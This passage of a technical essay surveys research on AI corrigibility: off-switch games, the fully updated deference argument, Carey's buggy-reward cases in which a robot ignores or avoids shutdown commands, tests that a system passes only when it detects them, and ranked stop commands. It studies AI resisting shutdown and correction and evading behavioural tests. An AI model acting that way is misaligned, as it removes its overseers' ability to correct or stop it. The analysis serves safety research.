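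Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a person who never errs. If the robot is certain of the reward function, waiting is optimal only for such a person. When the robot's belief about the value U of its plan is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan of value U, and its slope π′ measures how strongly the person's decision depends on that value. C is the event that the person goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss from a switch that goes off at random. Even with a perfectly reliable person, the gain shrinks quickly as the robot learns. If the robot's belief about U has a mean of 3, the gain is 0.25 when the standard deviation is 3 and 0.0004 when the standard deviation is 1.

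Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, because that makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

A false certificate can lead the robot to act when waiting would be better. On the street with the paved route past the nursery, that route is 2 minutes better under both R1 and R2. Suppose that switching the robot off sends the parcel by the quiet route. The robot expects the person to press the switch by mistake 27% of the time, so it calculates that waiting would lose 0.54 minutes on average. In fact, the person would press it 88% of the time, and waiting would save the equivalent of 3.5 minutes on average.

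### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that uncertainty gives an AI only a temporary reason to defer. Its article *Problem of fully updated deference* argues as follows:

1. An AI considers several reward functions, and no single outcome is nearly the best under all of them.
2. It believes that people's behaviour depends on which one is true, and that people left to themselves would do fairly well by that one.
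3. If people reach for the off switch, the AI's current best guess is therefore probably wrong, and handing over control looks better than picking another guess.
4. But the AI could also stay on, learn from people which reward function is true, and then maximise it. Premise 2 makes this possible, and a capable AI would expect a better result than people could get without it.
5. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

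If designers try to block step 4 by making the AI believe that it can't learn anything more from people, they also remove its reason to trust people's decisions, because premise 2 fails when people's behaviour reveals nothing about the true reward function. An AI whose uncertainty no observation can resolve maximises the average of its remaining reward functions, as if it had been sure of that average all along.

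The argument does no harm if learning ends at the true reward function. If it ends at a false one, the AI will resist correction, including any attempt to change its learning rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted part of this problem. In their game, the person's use of the switch is the only source of information about the reward. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide.

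Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Russell replied that "keep observing" is a plan too, and that an uncertain AI would submit it for approval unless the observing was guaranteed to be harmless. He added that an AI could become certain of a terrible reward function only if its prior gave the true one zero probability. He also said that if the closest function it could learn was only 0.1% worse for people, they would probably still do far better with the AI than without it.

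Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when more information is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that, under any learning rule anyone can state today, the AI's estimate of what people want would still be far off when it stops. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

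An ordinary design can give the truth zero probability even without an absurd prior. The delivery robot's design does so because its designers forgot about noise. The next question is how much is lost by acting on the closest available hypothesis. For the delivery robot, the loss is 4 minutes. Yudkowsky's prediction of catastrophe needs the further claim that the loss becomes enormous when a powerful system optimises for that hypothesis. The experiments on reward model over-optimisation make this claim more plausible but don't establish it.

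### When the reward function contains a bug

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through cases in which the learner's model contains a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a fact about the person that the robot has to learn. The robot's software has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it score the risky action as 2 or 54.

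A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because that action looks better in both cases. This loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No action in the game earns more than 2, so no strategy gives the person a positive expected result. Carey then tries several safeguards.

| Safeguard | What the faulty robot does | Person's best expected result |
|---|---|---|
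| A shutdown command that the robot may ignore | Ignores it | Negative |
| A hard-coded shutdown command | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the states where the command works | Avoids them | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot without the fault | 0 |
| The same, with a reward equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down | Shuts down if avoiding those states costs it anything, and avoids them if it gains anything | Positive or negative |

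The deference theorems assume that the robot has the right prior and the right form of reward function. Carey points out that people need an off switch most when something in the system is wrong, so the switch shouldn't depend on everything else being right.

### Obedience with the wrong features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can either follow it or act on its own estimate of the reward. If its model is correct, a Bayesian robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and better if the person makes mistakes. To do better, it must sometimes disobey. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

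Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots the wrong list of features. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more than robots with the correct list, and still got the full benefit of acting on their own estimates. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some would have done better by following every order. This makes sense because an order that depends on a missing feature looks like a mistake to the robot, whereas each extra feature gives it another possible reason for the order. They therefore advise designers to err on the side of too many features.

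They also propose a check for missing features:

1. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which was ten orders in the experiment.
2. For each of these orders, it finds the reward weights that make that single order most likely.
3. It checks whether the ordered action is the best one under those weights. With the right features, it nearly always is.
4. If too many orders fail, the robot obeys from then on. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate.

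In simulation, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. The check relies on the robot using the most likely weights. A Bayesian robot can reject even a reasonable first order because of its prior, so a rejection wouldn't be a clear sign that a feature was missing.

On the street with the paved route, an order to take the quiet route would fail the check, because neither a dislike of delay nor a dislike of lawns explains it. On the original street, a dislike of lawns explains the same person's order, so the robot passes the check.

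Carey describes a worse failure, in which the robot's software treats a good action and a bad action as the same action. The robot predicts every order correctly and passes the check, but it performs the bad action whenever it acts for itself, so if the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

### Recent results on deference

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot can be too confident for even a flawless person to correct it in time. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and the robot has to infer which of two shapes the person wants. The shape the person wants needs a block at the side next. The other shape needs a block at the side and another on top, in either order. A block at the side is therefore only twice as likely from someone who wants the first shape as from someone who wants the other.

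If the robot initially gives the right shape a probability of 25%, it raises this to 40% after seeing the person place a block at the side. It then puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person cannot prevent this.

They fix this with a robot that interprets each move as partly a message. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so the robot can infer the right shape from a block at the side. They prove that one move is enough whenever each goal has a move that can identify it. The person's goal must already be on the robot's list, so this robot still couldn't learn about noise.

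In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model the person as sending the robot a set of preferences, from which it learns. They prove that if the person is only partly rational, the robot must represent its own uncertainty about what the person wants to always remain under supervision. A reward model that gives each option a single score doesn't represent this uncertainty. They also show that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare makes them look less rational, because they may reverse their choice the next time. Looking less rational weakens the robot's reason to defer to them.

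*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that even a robot that shares the person's goals may refuse to shut down if it has information the person lacks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person as conditions for deference, and cites Carey's cases as evidence that a wrong prior can prevent deference.

### Asking less often instead of stopping

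One remedy is to keep asking after the certificate is issued, but less often. Suppose the delivery robot asks about one delivery in 20 after it has declared sufficiency, and one street in 50 has a nursery. On average, it will take 1,000 deliveries to ask about a street with a nursery, and by then it will have made 19 deliveries past nurseries without asking. This is acceptable if those deliveries only annoy someone, but not if a single mistake is a disaster. The robot also needs a way to respond to surprising answers, because updating the odds between R1 and R2 would teach it nothing about noise.

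### Asking when plausible hypotheses disagree

A learner can also ask questions only when its remaining hypotheses disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, do this for a learner that imitates a person instead of inferring a reward function. The learner keeps a posterior over models of how the person acts, and chooses the plausible ones by the same rule that Bengio and colleagues use in their bounds on harm. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to that action, and asks the person with the remaining probability.

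In the delivery job with β = 0.5, the person takes the short route 82% of the time under one model and 18% under the other. Each route's lowest probability across the two models is 18%, so the robot picks each route 18% of the time and asks the remaining 64% of the time. Once one model is no longer plausible, the robot stops asking.

Cohen and colleagues prove that questions become rarer over time, although they may never stop. For example, a robot that asks about its n-th delivery with probability 1/√n satisfies this kind of limit and would ask roughly 200 questions in its first 10,000 deliveries. They also prove that if the true model remains plausible, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the learner in charge. Unlike earlier guarantees for imitation, this one doesn't require a restart after mistakes.

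In the test case, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the learner considers about half a million possible models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, each with roughly 12,300 requests for a recommendation, the learner asked the agent about 487 times on average, and no client left. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than this result. With these settings, its upper bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is above 10⁵⁰, but the sum would be only 32,768 even if the learner asked at every step.

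As with Bengio and colleagues' bounds, one of the models must be true. On the street with the paved route, R1 and R2 both predict that the person will take that route 73% of the time, so the learner never asks. It also copies whatever the person does, including overlooking lawns.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

The off-switch calculation changes if the robot judges each option by its worst plausible outcome instead of its average. Suppose the robot is 95% sure of R2 but still treats R1 as plausible. If it takes the long route at once, its worst-case regret is 3. If it waits for a person with β = 0.5, that person makes the wrong decision 18% of the time, so its worst-case expected regret is 0.55. The robot therefore waits, although waiting was a loss on average.

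The robot can treat its human model in the same way. If it also considers a person who presses the switch at random, the worst case for waiting rises to 1.5, which is still better than 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested studying robots whose policies are robust to a whole class of human behaviour. The protection lasts only while the true combination of reward function and human model is on the robot's list and counts as plausible. A longer list gives more protection but makes the robot wait more often.

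### A short test set by a person

A person can also test the learner before relying on its certificate. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can be enough to verify that the learner's regret is below ε in every environment with the same states and true reward function, even if the actions, their effects, the discount factor and the starting states differ. Working out the learner's reward function in the same way would take more environments as the required precision rises.

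The result depends on strong assumptions. The tester must know the true reward function, be able to build any test environment, and see what the robot would do in every state of that environment. The robot must act optimally for some reward function, so that its behaviour in the two test environments shows how it would behave elsewhere.

Tests in a single environment can also be short. In one gridworld with an island, two comparisons were enough to verify any robot that met the paper's assumptions. The robot had to strictly prefer reaching the goal to wandering about, and walking on land to entering the water. If ties were allowed, a robot that gives everything a reward of zero would pass, though it might do anything.

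When testers can't write down their reward function, an algorithm can build the test from their preferences. In a driving simulation with a simulated tester, one six-question test, selected from 100 preferences, classified every robot correctly. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was right 72% of the time, which is too low for a safety check.

Unlike the other remedies, a test can bring in knowledge that the robot lacks. A tester who cares about noise can build a street with a nursery and watch the robot take the paved route. But if the tester overlooks lawns, the test will too. Tests of behaviour also fall short when a system can tell that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that good results then can't distinguish a system that always behaves well from one that does so only during tests.

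### A stop command that outranks the task

All these remedies except the test depend on the learner's hypotheses. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove or avoid it, and his examples show that this is hard to arrange.

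Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking the objectives, so that the robot compares plans by how well they do the task only if they are equally good at obeying a stop command. No time saving can then justify ignoring the command, whereas a robot with an ordinary penalty of, say, 1,000 minutes for ignoring it would still do so if it expected to save 1,001. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks separate rewards, and proves that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all the standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment that lets it shut down or tamper with its reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an AI already trying to maximise a person's reward, and offers a modification that designers can apply to any goal.

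With such a design, the person could still veto the learner's actions after a certificate had ended its questions. The veto works only if the learner recognises the command, which Carey's robot with the two merged actions could not do, and if someone notices that a command is needed. People who don't know that a nursery is on a delivery robot's route, for example, are unlikely to stop the robot because of it.

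### How much a learner must know to keep asking

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the Occam's razor argument, and Rohin Shah, who led the experiment on learning biases, disagree about how much an AI must already know about human values before it can safely rely on asking. Shah thinks that in a new situation, a well-motivated AI can clearly describe the options and their consequences and ask people which they want, so it doesn't need to work out for itself how their values apply. If the answer would depend on the wording, it can ask people how they want the question worded.

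Armstrong replies that asking well already takes a lot of knowledge. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is pointless unless a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. The AI has to know which questions matter, how to word them without steering the answer, and what the answer implies about the person's values, which he thinks it can't learn from observation alone. He also thinks the term "well-motivated" hides much of the problem, because a badly motivated AI could follow every rule about asking and still manipulate the people it asks.

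Shah's counterexample is a person, Alice, who wants to help an alien. She would start by learning how the alien thinks and would be very cautious until she had. She would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones, unless the alien had very strange values, such as believing that saying a certain word is the worst thing that could happen. Armstrong doubts that she could help a sufficiently alien creature, because she would use human assumptions to interpret what it does and says.

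They agree that an AI doesn't need to know all human values in advance, only enough about their structure to work out the rest as needed. Armstrong's cat example shows that asking depends on prior knowledge, but not that this knowledge must be nearly complete. A robot that knows only that people usually object to harming animals has enough reason to ask about the cat. The delivery robot would need some reason to suspect that noise might matter, and a way to detect noise, before it could ask about the nursery.
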